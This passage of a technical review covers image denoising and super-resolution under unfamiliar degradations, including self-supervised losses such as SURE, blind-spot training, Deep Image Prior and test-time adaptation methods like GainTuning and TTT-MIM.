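The same study tested an older argument for classical methods. Earlier researchers had designed tiny disturbances of the measurements to do as much damage as possible to neural networks' results, and found that these hardly affected the classical method. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues designed a separate disturbance against each method, using ten knee scans. The one designed against the classical method badly damaged its results but affected the U-Net only mildly. They also checked 22 scans with small injuries or other abnormalities marked on them, and the methods ranked in the same order for recovering these details as for overall quality.

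### All-in-one restorers

Since 2022, much work on photographs has gone into all-in-one restorers, single networks that handle several kinds of damage and usually have to identify which kind is present. Their training data is more varied than EDSR+'s, but they still lose quality on images outside it.

*Learning Continuous Wasserstein Barycenter Space for Generalized All-in-One Image Restoration* (2026) reports scores on the same light-rain photographs for restorers trained with light rain and restorers trained with heavy rain, so a true gap can be calculated for rain. Restormer scored 34.81 dB after training with light rain and 28.76 dB after training with heavy rain, a gap of 6.1 dB. For BaryIR, which the paper introduces, the gap was 1.4 dB (38.10 against 36.69). Six other restorers had gaps between 2.0 and 4.4 dB, so the size of the gap depended heavily on the network's design.

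In the opposite direction, with training on light rain and testing on heavy rain, every restorer scored between 13.6 and 17.3 dB. Those scores are very low, but heavy rain also hides more of the picture. Without matching scores for restorers trained on heavy rain, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the unfamiliar input. *Degradation-Consistent Test-Time Adaptation for All-in-One Image Restoration* reports that adapting a restorer at test time gained up to 4.57 dB over existing restorers on the same heavy-rain collection, so some of the loss is recoverable.

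Unfamiliar noise levels reduce quality more. Restormer, trained on noise with a standard deviation of 15, 25 and 50, fell from 27.85 dB at 50 to 13.76 dB at 75, and BaryIR fell from 28.25 to 22.85 dB. If squared error grows in proportion to the noise level, as Mohan and colleagues estimated, the stronger noise should have lowered scores by about 1.8 dB. The remaining loss, about 12 dB for Restormer and 3.6 dB for BaryIR, would then come from the noise level being unfamiliar.

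The size of Restormer's drop in quality is doubtful, though. At a noise level of 60, it scored only 18.30 dB, while the four models in *Learning to Restore More*, trained at the same three noise levels, all scored above 27 dB. Some other difference in the training or testing must explain the gap.

Lin and colleagues ran a broader test. They damaged one set of city photographs in 50 ways, each combining one to five kinds of damage, first with settings inside the training range and then with settings outside it. Six restoration networks scored between 2.2 and 3.1 dB lower on average outside the range. Their ranking stayed the same, as in the MRI study, and the better ones lost slightly more. Lin and colleagues didn't train any network on the wider settings, so the test can't show how much of the loss came from the settings being unfamiliar. Enlarging their own network from 154 million to 2.9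 billion parameters raised its scores by about 0.5 dB on both familiar and unfamiliar settings, so the difference between them stayed at 3.1 dB.

The ranking did change on real photographs. After training on seven kinds of mostly artificial damage, MoCE-IR scored 14.29 dB on a set of photographs with real motion blur. That was over 10 dB less than the older AirNet, which it had beaten on all the averages in the artificial test. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the network misidentifying the damage. Many all-in-one restorers send an image to parts of the network that specialise in one kind of damage, and an unfamiliar image may be sent to the wrong part.

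One of their experiments supports this explanation. Increasing the number of damage groups from 4 to 16, each with its own specialist, raised scores on familiar damage from 23.75 to 24.30 dB, while scores on unfamiliar damage stayed at about 18.5 dB. Letting the network send doubtful images to less specialised parts raised the score on unfamiliar damage to 19.45 dB. But misdiagnosis doesn't always do much harm. In *Bend the Basics* (2026), a restorer given the wrong label for the damage lost only 0.81 dB, though on kinds of damage it had been trained on.

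The best current evidence on real photographs comes from comparing the decibel scores of Lin and colleagues' 2.9-billion-parameter network, which was trained on artificial damage, with those of specialist networks trained on each target collection.

| Test photographs | Trained on artificial damage | Specialist trained on target data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone noise (SIDD) | 38.72 | 40.30 | 1.6 |
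| Motion blur (RealBlur-J) | 30.81 | 36.27 | 5.5 |
| Out-of-focus blur (DPDD) | 24.91 | 25.98 | 1.1 |
| Rain (RealRain) | 31.37 | 43.93 | 12.6 |
| Snow (RealSnow) | 28.88 | 30.94 | 2.1 |
| Bad weather (WeatherStream) | 23.30 | 23.15 | −0.2 |

The raw scores here are a poor guide to how far the network trails the specialist. Both scored lowest on the bad-weather photographs, with no visible gap between them. The network trailed furthest on real rain, where it had its second-best score.

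These differences are approximate, because the specialists are different and much smaller networks. The differences can also understate the true gap. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the large network on just five snowy photographs and their clean versions, it reached 33.28 dB, well above the specialist. Its true gap on snow was therefore at least 4.4 dB.

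## What can one degraded image teach a network?

External learning computes its loss by comparing the network's output with a clean image. At test time only the degraded image y is available, so adaptation and zero-shot restoration must compute their loss from y and what the user knows about the degradation model.

Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, set a standard for such losses. A self-supervised loss S is unbiased if, on average, it equals the true loss plus a constant:

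average of S(θ) = average of ‖h(y; θ) − x‖² + constant

The constant doesn't depend on the parameters θ, so both sides are smallest at the same θ. The averages are over many random draws of the noise, and a single image has only one draw per pixel. But it has thousands or millions of pixels, and each depends mostly on its near neighbours, so by the law of large numbers the loss on one large image is close to its average. Tachella and Davies note that a single image is sometimes enough.

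### Degrading the image again

One way to get a training pair is to treat the test image as the clean one and damage it further. ZSSR, the zero-shot super-resolution method of Shocher and colleagues, does this in five steps:

1. Shrink the test image y to several smaller sizes. These copies and y itself serve as training targets, which the paper calls "fathers".
2. Shrink each father by the desired enlargement factor to get its "son".
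3. Rotate each pair by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and mirror it, which gives eight versions.
4. Starting from random parameters, train a small network to turn sons into fathers.
5. Apply the trained network to y, which gives an image larger than any it trained on.

If d is the shrinking operation and F a father, the loss is

S(θ) = Σ |h(d(F); θ) − F|

with the sum running over the pairs and their pixels. The network has eight hidden layers and adds only a correction to a simple interpolation of the son. Each training step uses one random crop, usually 128 by 128 pixels, and picks larger fathers more often because they are closer to the original image. The learning rate starts at 0.001. The program divides it by ten whenever the random scatter of the error outweighs its downward trend, and stops at 0.000001.

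For large enlargements, ZSSR works in stages and adds each intermediate result to the high-resolution training examples for the next stage. Using six stages instead of one gained about 0.2 dB but raised the runtime per image from 54 seconds to about 5 minutes on a graphics card of the time.

The method relies on small patterns that recur at different sizes within one picture. Earlier studies of hundreds of photographs found that almost any patch of 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels reappears elsewhere in the same image, at the same or another scale. Shocher and colleagues show a building with balconies of several sizes. The handrails on the smallest balconies are too fine to make out, but a larger balcony has a visible handrail, which is evidence of what the small ones should look like. There is no such evidence for a detail that has no larger counterpart in the image.

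ZSSR also needs d to match the operator that produced y. Otherwise, the network learns to undo the wrong damage. In the blurred-photograph test, results were about 0.9 dB worse with estimated kernels than with true ones. Training the network to recover y from a further degraded copy suits shrinking because a shrunken photograph still looks like a photograph. It suits blur less well because a network learning to remove a second blur from y never has to produce an edge sharper than those in y.

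If y is noisy, the fathers are noisy too. Shocher and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 5 grey levels to the sons but not the fathers improved results for several kinds of damage. Image detail tends to recur across scales but noise doesn't, so the added noise trains the network to ignore whatever doesn't recur.

The same trick can adapt a denoiser. Tirer and colleagues describe a method that adds fresh noise to patches of y and trains the network to recover the patches as they were:

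S(θ) = Σ |h(patch + new noise; θ) − patch|

This assumes that y already shows the clean image's patterns fairly clearly. Suppose the clean signal has variance 1, the noise in y has variance 0.1, and the program adds noise of variance 1 to y. Multiplying the result by 1.1/2.1 = 0.52 recovers y with the least squared error, and this factor is close to the 1/2.1 = 0.48 that would best recover the clean signal. If the noise in y also has variance 1, the two factors are 2/3 and 1/3, so the network learns to keep twice as much of its input as it should.

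### Hiding pixels

A network trained to reproduce y from y can simply copy its input, noise included. *Noise2Void* (2018) prevents copying by giving the network a blind spot: to predict a pixel, it may use the pixel's surroundings but not the pixel itself. The loss compares the prediction with the noisy value at the hidden position:

S(θ) = Σᵢ (hᵢ(y without pixel i; θ) − yᵢ)²

The noisy target works because the observed value is yᵢ = xᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the noise. Expanding the square gives

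(hᵢ − yᵢ)² = (hᵢ − xᵢ)² − 2(hᵢ − xᵢ)eᵢ + eᵢ²

If the noise averages zero and is independent from pixel to pixel, the surrounding pixels don't help predict eᵢ, so the middle term averages zero. The last term averages to the noise variance, which doesn't depend on the network. The loss is therefore unbiased for any network with a blind spot, and computing it doesn't require knowing how strong the noise is.

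The argument fails when noise is correlated between pixels. Cameras record only one colour per pixel and fill in the others from neighbouring pixels, which spreads each pixel's noise to the pixels around it. On a flat grey wall where the noise has variance σ² and a correlation of 0.5 between adjacent pixels, the perfect output of plain grey has a loss of σ². Adding half of the neighbour's noise to the grey lowers the loss to 0.75σ² but raises the true error from zero to 0.25σ². Training therefore moves the network from the perfect output to a noisy one.

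The blind spot also reduces accuracy when the noise is independent, because the hidden pixel contains useful information. *Noise2Void* predicts that its accuracy will be slightly lower than an ordinary network's. The loss is greatest for details that the network can't infer from the surrounding pixels, such as a star that fills a single pixel.

Self2Self, which Tirer and colleagues describe, hides many pixels at once. For a random mask m that is 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones, the loss is

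S(θ) = Σ over masks ‖(1 − m) · (h(m · y; θ) − y)‖²

Self2Self switches off random parts of the network during training, a technique called dropout, and averages the outputs over many dropout masks. The averaging improves the result, and the method isn't sensitive to when training stops. But it still assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so correlated noise breaks it.

### Stein's unbiased risk estimate

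If the noise is Gaussian and its variance σ² is known, the network can see every pixel. The statistician Charles Stein published a formula in 1981 that estimates the squared error without the clean image. For an image of n pixels,

SURE = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − nσ²

SURE stands for Stein's unbiased risk estimate, where "risk" means average error. The divergence, div h(y), measures how closely the network copies each pixel. It is the sum over all pixels of ∂hᵢ/∂yᵢ, the rate at which output pixel i changes when only input pixel i changes.

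To derive the formula, write y = x + e and expand the true error:

‖h − x‖² = ‖h − y‖² + 2e · (h − y) + ‖e‖²

‖e‖² averages nσ². So does e · y, because the noise is unrelated to the clean image. Stein proved that for Gaussian noise, e · h(y) averages σ² times the average divergence of h. Substituting these averages gives SURE.

With SURE, a network can no longer reach zero loss by copying its input. If it returns y unchanged, the first term is zero but the divergence is n, so SURE = 2nσ² − nσ² = nσ², which is the expected squared error of leaving all the noise in.

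The simplest useful example is an estimator that multiplies every pixel by the same number a. Its divergence is n · a. With M for the mean squared pixel value of y, dividing SURE by n gives

SURE/n = (1 − a)²M + 2σ²a − σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = 1 − σ²/M

When the noise variance is 1 and the noisy values have a mean square of 2, SURE is smallest at a = 0.5. The clean signal then has variance 1, so this matches the best value from the earlier shrinkage example. SURE gives an error of 0.5 at a = 0.5 and 0.835 at a = 0.909, the best value for noise of variance 0.1. Both match the errors calculated earlier using the clean signal's variance. Without the divergence term, the minimum would be at a = 1, which removes no noise.

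For a real network, an exact divergence needs a separate derivative for every pixel. *Training Deep Learning Based Denoisers without Ground Truth Data* (2018) uses a cheaper approximation by Ramani and colleagues. It draws a random image b with independent standard Gaussian pixels, adds a tiny multiple ε of it to the input, and runs the network again:

div h(y) ≈ b · (h(y + εb) − h(y)) / ε

The dot product multiplies each entry of b by the change in the matching output pixel and adds the results. Each change mixes the effects of all the input pixels, but products of different entries of b average to zero, so on average only the effect of each input pixel on its matching output pixel remains. For an image with 10,000 pixels, this estimate takes one extra run of the network instead of 10,000 derivatives. For the estimator a · y, it equals a · ‖b‖², which is typically within about 1.4% of the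 exact n · a at that image size.

SURE can train a network from scratch on one image. *Unsupervised Learning with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator* (2018) used it to denoise a picture with a convolutional network trained only on that picture.

Assuming the wrong noise variance gives a wrong answer. In the example above, assuming a variance of 0.5 gives a = 0.75, assuming 1.5 gives a = 0.25, and either mistake raises the error from 0.5 to 0.625. *Noise2Score* (2021) lists three other drawbacks. The results depend critically on the settings of the random probe, noise that isn't Gaussian needs a different formula, such as one derived for Poisson noise (the random variation in counts of photons), and the network must be trained again for each new noise variance. The last drawback matters less for test-time adaptation, which changes the network for each image anyway.

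### The right shrinkage from one input

Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues showed that one observation can be enough even if nobody supplies the noise variance. In the earlier shrinkage example, with d known patterns in a list of n numbers, write Py for the observation projected onto the patterns. Their loss for the shrinkage factor a is

S(a) = ‖y − a · Py‖² + (2ad / (n − d)) · ‖y − Py‖²

The part y − Py lies outside all the patterns, so it contains only noise. It has n − d independent components, so its squared length divided by n − d estimates the noise variance s². The divergence of a · Py is a · d, so the second term is SURE's divergence term with an estimated variance in place of a known one.

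To find the best a, write p for ‖Py‖²/d, the average energy inside the patterns, and r for ‖y − Py‖²/(n − d), the average energy outside them. The loss becomes

S(a) = (1 − a)² · d · p + 2a · d · r + (n − d) · r

and its minimum is at a = 1 − r/p. For large d and n − d, p is close to 1 + s² and r is close to s², so

a = 1 − s²/(1 + s²) = 1/(1 + s²)

This is the best shrinkage for the test noise, whatever noise the training data had.

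This works because the input is large. Suppose s² = 1 and there are many more components outside the patterns than inside. With d = 100 patterns, random variation in p changes a by about 0.07, which raises the average error from 0.5 to about 0.51. With 10,000 patterns, a changes by about 0.007, and the increase in error is about a hundredth as large. With a single pattern, p would depend on one random number and a would be nearly useless.

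The loss assumes that the patterns haven't changed. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues point out that it is designed for changes in noise variance and that other shifts may need different losses.

### Data consistency and the null space

When the operator does more than add noise, the obvious requirement is that the output, degraded again, reproduces the measurement:

S(θ) = ‖f(h(y; θ)) − y‖²

This needs a correct operator f and weak noise, because a perfect fit also reproduces the noise. In pure denoising, f leaves the image unchanged, so the loss is smallest when the network simply returns y. Shocher and colleagues use a related correction, back-projection, which adjusts ZSSR's output until its shrunken version matches the input. They switch it off for poor-quality images.

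Even without noise, data consistency can't identify the clean image if the operator discards information. Suppose f averages neighbouring pixels in pairs and one measured value is 15. The pairs (10, 20), (15, 15) and (0, 30) all have that average, so all three have zero loss. The difference between any two of them is a null-space component, a change to the image that doesn't affect the measurement. If f is linear and f(v) = 0, then f(x + v) = f(x), so adding any multiple of v to the image doesn't change the loss. Fourfold super-resolution has one measured number for every sixteen pixels, which leaves fifteen dimensions undetermined.

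Correcting for the noise with SURE doesn't remove this freedom. *Equivariant Splitting* (2025) gives the general result for losses of this kind when the operator is incomplete:

h(y) = A†A · E[x | y] + v(y)

Here A is the operator, A†A keeps only the components that A records, and E[x | y] is the conditional mean. The function v can take any values in the null space of A. Such a loss therefore trains the network to do as well as possible on the measured part but does not constrain the rest. Tirer and colleagues describe a generalised SURE for blurred or shrunken images that has the same limit, since it estimates the error of the measured components only.

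A way to test more than the fit is to hide some of the measurements from the network and score its predictions of them. Terris, Hurault and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruct Anything Model*, write this splitting loss as

S(θ) = average over masks m of ‖(1 − m) · (A h(m · y; θ) − y)‖²

Self2Self's loss can also be applied to measurements instead of pixels, assuming that the noise is independent between measurements. In MRI, the network then learns to predict some recorded frequencies from others. The frequencies that the scanner skipped are never used as targets, so the method relies on the network to fill them in using what it learned from the recorded ones.

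### Shifts and rotations

Information about the null space can come from a general fact about the images. If a photograph is plausible, then the same photograph moved a few pixels to the left is usually about as plausible. The equivariant imaging loss, which Terris and colleagues use for adaptation, turns this into a training signal. The program reconstructs an image x̂ = h(y), shifts or rotates it with a transformation T, simulates the measurement of the transformed image, and reconstructs again. The second reconstruction should equal the transformed first one:

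S(θ) = average over T of ‖T x̂ − h(A T x̂)‖²

If the pair-averaging operator produces the measurements 15 and 35, a network that repeats each measurement twice returns 15, 15, 35, 35, and its data-consistency loss is zero. Shifting this row by one place, with the last pixel moved to the front, gives 35, 15, 15, 35. The pair averages are now 25 and 25, so the network returns four pixels of 25, each off by 10. The new loss rules out this network, which data consistency alone does not, because the shift makes the operator average different pairs of pixels.

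The loss can't be used alone, because a network that always returns a blank image satisfies it perfectly. Terris and colleagues therefore add it, with a weight of 0.1, to a second loss that enforces agreement with the measurement.

The transformation must also change what the operator records. Shifting an image changes only the phases of its Fourier coefficients, so in a simple single-coil MRI scan, the mask discards the same frequencies before and after the shift, and the network learns nothing new. Rotating the image can help because it moves skipped frequencies to recorded positions. But the transformed image must still resemble a real one. Brain scans come in a standard orientation, so a quarter turn produces an image unlike any real scan.

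*Equivariance2Inverse* (2025), a study of CT reconstruction, notes that researchers have used this kind of loss successfully but have not proved that it is unbiased. *Equivariant Splitting* does have a guarantee that its loss converges to the supervised loss when the set of images is invariant under the transformations it uses. It combines these transformations with hidden measurements, in effect treating the data from one operator as if several had recorded it. This guarantee concerns averages over a whole distribution of images, and one test image may be too small a sample of it.

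### Why a network fits structure before noise

The losses above differ in how they prevent a network from copying the noise. The network's architecture also gives some protection if training stops in time. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) found this in *Deep Image Prior*, using networks that had no training data.

They gave a convolutional network with about two million parameters a fixed input of random numbers z and trained it from random parameters to output one particular image:

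S(θ) = ‖h(z; θ) − y‖²

"Deep Image Prior" fits a network to four targets: a natural photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the photograph with its pixels scrambled, and pure noise. The network has enough parameters to reproduce almost any image, including the noise if given enough steps. But the loss fell much faster for the two recognisable photographs than for the scrambled pixels or the noise. The paper describes the network as having a high "impedance" to noise and a low one to signal.

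As the network is fitted to a noisy photograph, its output comes close to the clean picture before it reproduces the noise. On nine colour images with noise of σ = 25, the output after 1,800 steps scored 29.22 dB. Averaging the outputs of the last steps raised this to 30.43 dB, and averaging over two runs as well raised it to 31.00 dB. The colour version of BM3D, an older method that filters similar patches together, scored 31.42 dB. The network had not been trained on other images, so whatever it contributed came from its structure.

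After 2,400 training steps on a photograph damaged by JPEG compression, the network reproduced most of the picture without the compression blocks. After 50,000 steps, it reproduced the blocks too.

The method can also handle missing information if its loss is replaced with data consistency, ‖f(h(z; θ)) − y‖². For fourfold super-resolution on Set5, a standard set of five images, it scored 29.90 dB, compared with 28.43 dB for bicubic interpolation and 32.10 dB for a network trained on many other images. The network's structure filled in part of the null space, though less well than a learned prior. Ulyanov and colleagues didn't expect the method to fill large holes that require knowledge of the subject, such as a missing part of a face.

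Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, traced the effect to the network fitting low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, before high ones, which carry fine detail and much of the noise. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) proved for a simple network of this kind that gradient descent with early stopping removes noise from natural images.

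Suppose each training step removes 1% of the remaining error in the smooth part of an image, but only 0.01% in the finest part. After 500 steps, the network has reproduced 99.3% of the smooth part and 4.9% of the finest part, where much of the noise lies. After 50,000 steps, it has reproduced 99.3% of the finest part as well. Stopping at 500 steps leaves out most of this noise, but also most of any equally fine real texture.

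The method therefore depends on choosing when to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) call the problem "early learning then overfitting" in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*. The best step at which to stop varies with the image and the noise, but Ulyanov and colleagues used a fixed number of steps for each task.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, found that two independent noisy copies of the same image are enough to choose a nearly optimal stopping point. The network trains on one copy, and its output is compared with the other. As with hidden pixels, noise that was not in the training copy adds only a constant, on average, to the squared difference, so this difference is lowest where the true error is lowest. From a single noisy image, they construct a substitute for the second copy. Their methods don't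 need an accurate estimate of the noise level, and they beat earlier stopping rules, including the previous best, which is based on how much the output fluctuates between steps.

In MRI, Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues set aside a random fraction of the scan's measured frequencies, train on the rest, and stop when the error on the held-out part starts to rise.

Changing the loss can reduce the need to stop training at exactly the right time. Tirer and colleagues compare the plain squared loss with SURE for the same kind of network. With the plain loss, the true error falls, then rises as the network starts to fit the noise, while the divergence grows. With SURE, the divergence stays under control and the error doesn't rise.

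Early stopping matters just as much for a pretrained network, which starts closer to a good output but can still fit the noise if training continues. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues chose plain data consistency as their loss partly because convolutional networks are good models of images even before training.

### When a step on the substitute loss helps

All of these methods change the parameters to lower S, while the aim is to lower the true loss L, the distance from the clean image. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, worked out when the first achieves the second. One gradient step on S changes the parameters to

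θ′ = θ − η ∇S(θ)

For a small step, the change in L is its gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − η ∇L(θ) · ∇S(θ)

The true loss falls if the dot product ∇L · ∇S is positive, meaning the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and rises if it is negative.

The step must also be small enough. If the curvature of L is at most β, the approximation can be wrong by at most (β/2) · η² · ‖∇S‖². Sun and colleagues assume a convex L, gradients no longer than G, and a dot product larger than some ε > 0. With a step size of η = ε/(βG²), the loss then falls by at least

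ηε − (β/2)η²G² = ε²/(2βG²)

In the shrinkage example, an estimator trained at noise variance 0.1 and tested at 1.0 starts with a = 0.909, which should fall to 0.5. At the starting value, the slope of the true error for each pattern is +1.64, but the slope of the plain fit ‖y − a · Py‖² is −0.36. A gradient step on the plain fit therefore raises a and makes the result worse.

For an estimator trained at noise variance 1.0 and tested at 0.1, a starts at 0.5 and should rise to 0.909. At the start, the slope of the true error is −0.9 and that of the plain fit is −1.1, so steps on the plain fit help at first. The error falls from 0.275 to 0.091, then climbs to 0.1 if a continues to 1. Early stopping would help in this case but not in the earlier one, where even the first step increases the error. SURE works in both cases because its slope equals that of the true error on average.

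Sun and colleagues tested the condition on image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. Their self-supervised task was to guess whether a program had rotated the test image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Across 75 test sets with different kinds and strengths of image damage, the average dot product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from adaptation. The networks aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but its condition still predicted the gains well.

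In a test on video frames, adaptation didn't improve the recognition of aeroplanes. The network adapted by predicting how each frame had been rotated, a task that provides no useful gradient when it is trivial or impossible. Many of those frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and an aeroplane against an empty sky often looks equally natural at any angle.

The condition also shows how data consistency can make an output worse even when the measurements contain no noise. Suppose an output has an error of 1 in a component that the operator records and an error of 3 in one that it doesn't. The same parameters produce both components, so an update that corrects the recorded one also changes the other. If the update lowers the recorded error to 0.9 and raises the unrecorded one to 3.05, the data-consistency loss falls from 1 to 0.81, while the true squared error rises from 10 to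 10.11.

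## How is a denoising or super-resolution network adapted to one photograph?

A gradient step on a self-supervised loss can raise the true error, so adaptation methods limit how far the network moves from its pretrained state. Most follow the same procedure:

1. Load the pretrained parameters θ₀.
2. Compute a self-supervised loss S from the degraded photograph y and take K small gradient steps, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η · ∇S(θₖ).
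3. Restore y with the adjusted parameters.
4. Discard the adjusted parameters and load θ₀ again for the next photograph.

Resetting the network after each photograph prevents a bad adjustment to one from harming the results on the next. Some methods let the network keep learning across a stream of images instead, so their scores don't show what adaptation does for someone with a single picture.

The designer has to choose the loss, the parameters to change and the number of steps. Changing more parameters or taking more steps lets the network correct more of the mismatch between its training data and the photograph, but also lets it fit more of the noise.

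### One gain per filter

Mohan, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Denoising via GainTuning*, gave the network very little freedom. Each layer of a convolutional network applies many small filters to the image. GainTuning keeps every pretrained filter and multiplies it by a single number, the gain γ:

adjusted filter = γ · pretrained filter

The same gain γ also multiplies the filter's additive constant. The denoiser DnCNN has about 1,200 gains, compared with more than 660,000 filter weights. To fit the gains, the program makes 100 passes, each through 5,000 random patches of 50 by 50 pixels cut from the noisy photograph.

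The researchers trained DnCNN on Gaussian noise up to σ = 55, then fitted the gains with SURE, the blind-spot loss or noise resampling. Noise resampling, which comes from an earlier method called LIDIA, denoises the photograph once, treats the result as clean, adds fresh noise and trains the network to remove it. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

| Training images | Test images | Test noise σ | Before | SURE | Noise resampling | Blind spot |
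|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 30 | 29.52 | 29.62 | 29.63 | 29.50 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 80 | 18.48 | 24.57 | 24.11 | 22.93 |
| Simple shapes | Photographs | 30 | 27.31 | 28.60 | 28.29 | 27.39 |
| Photographs | City buildings | 30 | 28.35 | 28.79 | 28.79 | 28.29 |
| Photographs | Scanned documents | 30 | 30.02 | 30.73 | 30.57 | 29.23 |

On familiar images and noise, GainTuning with SURE raised the score by about 0.1 dB on average. Only three of about 400 such runs lowered it, by at most 0.02 dB.

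The 6.1 dB gain at σ = 80 is much larger, but better training would have made it unnecessary. GainTuning works here by shrinking the additive part of the network's output, which a bias-free network lacks. Without any tuning, a bias-free network scored 24.94 dB on the same test, and a DnCNN trained on noise up to σ = 100 scored 24.88 dB.

Unfamiliar image content is a better test of adaptation. The network trained on simple shapes with flat interiors averaged each pixel over a wide area, which blurred the texture of real photographs. After tuning, its averages followed local detail more closely. Images with repeated patterns benefited most, because repetition gives the network several noisy examples of the same pattern.

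The blind-spot loss lowered the score in three of the five rows. DnCNN had learned to use a pixel's noisy value when estimating its clean value, and this loss trains it to ignore the noisy value. The drop is smaller in strong noise, where the noisy value carries less information.

Mohan and colleagues also tried adjusting all the parameters, which often overfitted. The test setup favoured adjusting only the gains, because it ran for 1,000 steps without early stopping. On the images of city buildings, which are full of repeated windows, adjusting all the parameters clearly beat adjusting only the gains.

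GainTuning was more useful on electron microscope images of a platinum particle on a cerium oxide support. Each frame lasted only 0.025 seconds and was very noisy, with a PSNR of about 3 dB. No clean images existed, so the researchers trained a blind-spot network on 5,583 simulated images. The network blurred the pattern of atoms in the support, but recovered it after GainTuning with the blind-spot loss. Noise resampling failed here, probably because the pattern was missing from the first denoised image and therefore from the training target. Without a clean image, the researchers could not compute a score, so they compared the results visually with an average of 40 noisy frames.

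### Camera noise without a noise model

Neither SURE nor the simple blind-spot loss suits the processed, correlated noise of ordinary phone pictures. Mansour and colleagues designed TTT-MIM (test-time training with masked image modelling) for such noise. In masked image modelling, a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

Adaptation begins with a change to the original training. A U-Net gets two small output networks, or heads. The main head estimates the noise, which the program subtracts from the photograph to give a denoised image d. The auxiliary head receives the U-Net's features for a copy of the photograph with 60% of its area hidden in squares of 7 by 7 pixels, and from these it reconstructs the whole noisy photograph, r. Training uses pairs of noisy and clean images for the main head and only the noisy images for the auxiliary head, and gives the two errors equal weight.

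At test time there is no clean image for the main head, so r takes its place:

S(θ) = average over hidden pixels of |r − y| + 0.01 · |d − r|

The first term adapts the shared network and the auxiliary head to the new photograph. The second moves the denoised image closer to the reconstruction. The program treats r as fixed in the second term, because otherwise the two heads could lower the loss by producing the same meaningless image.

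The reconstruction r is a surprisingly poor target. In one example it never scored above 17.7 dB, yet five steps raised the denoised image from 22.98 to 29.05 dB. Mansour and colleagues attribute the gain to early stopping, because the network fits the image before it fits the noise, as in Deep Image Prior. The hidden squares probably help too. Most neighbours of a hidden pixel are also hidden, so the network has little chance to copy noise that has spread between pixels.

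After eight steps, the program produces the output and resets the parameters. The researchers chose the number of steps using a small validation set of ordinary photographs and kept it the same for every test.

The scores below, in decibels, come from adapting the network to each image separately. "Fine-tuned" is the same network trained further on pairs of noisy and clean images like the test images. The last column gives the share of the gap between the unadapted and fine-tuned networks that adaptation closed. Most test sets had only ten images.

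| Test images | Unadapted | Adapted | Fine-tuned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone photographs (SIDD) | 28.98 | 33.58 | 37.78 | 52% |
| Camera photographs (DND) | 35.08 | 36.91 | 38.77 | 50% |
| Camera photographs (PolyU) | 38.06 | 38.33 | 39.35 | 21% |
| Microscope images | 43.71 | 44.70 | 45.14 | 69% |
| CT images | 43.73 | 46.05 | 51.45 | 30% |
| MRI images | 27.87 | 29.87 | 32.60 | 42% |
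| Gaussian noise, twice the training variance | 28.03 | 29.65 | 30.39 | 69% |
| Gaussian noise, four times the training variance | 23.00 | 27.35 | 30.75 | 56% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 23.46 | 25.86 | 32.46 | 27% |
| Poisson noise | 32.66 | 32.91 | 34.89 | 11% |

The paper prints 34.8% for PolyU, but its own scores work out at 21%.

On SIDD, adaptation removed about 65% of the unadapted network's squared error without a clean image or an estimate of the noise. The network fine-tuned on real pairs of noisy and clean images still did 4.2 dB better, so adapting to one phone photograph was a poor substitute for training on many such pairs.

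The share of the gap closed can mislead when the gap is small. Microscope images have one of the highest shares but gained only 1 dB, while salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, has a low share but gained 2.4 dB. Mansour and colleagues suggest that salt-and-pepper and Poisson noise differ too much from the Gaussian training noise for the network to learn their structure from one image.

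The researchers also adapted the network to whole test sets at once. With 4,000 SIDD photographs, its score rose from 31.60 to 39.69 dB, closing about 75% of the gap. But more images didn't always help, and on 12,000 photographs with Poisson noise, the standard method lowered the score from 34.19 to 33.26 dB.

These larger tests also show which parameters matter. Adjusting only the scales and offsets in the network's normalization layers raised the score on the strongest Gaussian noise from 23.18 to 28.60 dB, close to the full method's 28.93 dB. On SIDD the same adjustment gave 31.24 dB, slightly worse than no adaptation. The Gaussian result agrees with the earlier shrinkage example, where one number was enough to correct a change in noise strength. The camera noise in SIDD has a different structure, which rescaling what the network already computes doesn't seem to capture. These results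 don't directly evaluate GainTuning, which adjusts different parameters with a different loss.

Leaving the main head fixed also failed on SIDD, scoring 31.21 dB. Adapting the head with a blind-spot loss gave 36.52 dB, so the head had to change. On these photographs, the reconstruction was the better target despite its poor quality. Using a fixed number of steps reduced quality somewhat. Choosing the best number for each test set using the clean images raised the average score by another 0.5 dB.

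### Pretraining on hidden pixels alone

A network can't come to depend on Gaussian noise if it has never been trained to remove it. In *Masked Pre-training Enables Universal Zero-shot Denoiser*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) pretrained a network to predict randomly hidden pixels in clean photographs, with 70% of the pixels hidden in one example. Averaging its predictions for a noisy photograph over many random masks already removed some noise, although the training data had included no noisy images.

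To improve on that average, they continue training on the noisy photograph itself, a stage they call iterative filling. At each step the program

- hides a new random set of pixels in y and runs the network,
- takes a gradient step on the squared error between its predictions for the hidden pixels and their noisy values, and
- blends those predictions into a running average, leaving the other pixels of the average unchanged.

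For a hidden pixel, the update is

average ← β · average + (1 − β) · prediction

where β sets how much of the old value to keep. The final average is the output. Test-time training repeats the pretraining task, so the network doesn't have to switch to a new objective, and each pixel's result combines many predictions made without its own noisy value.

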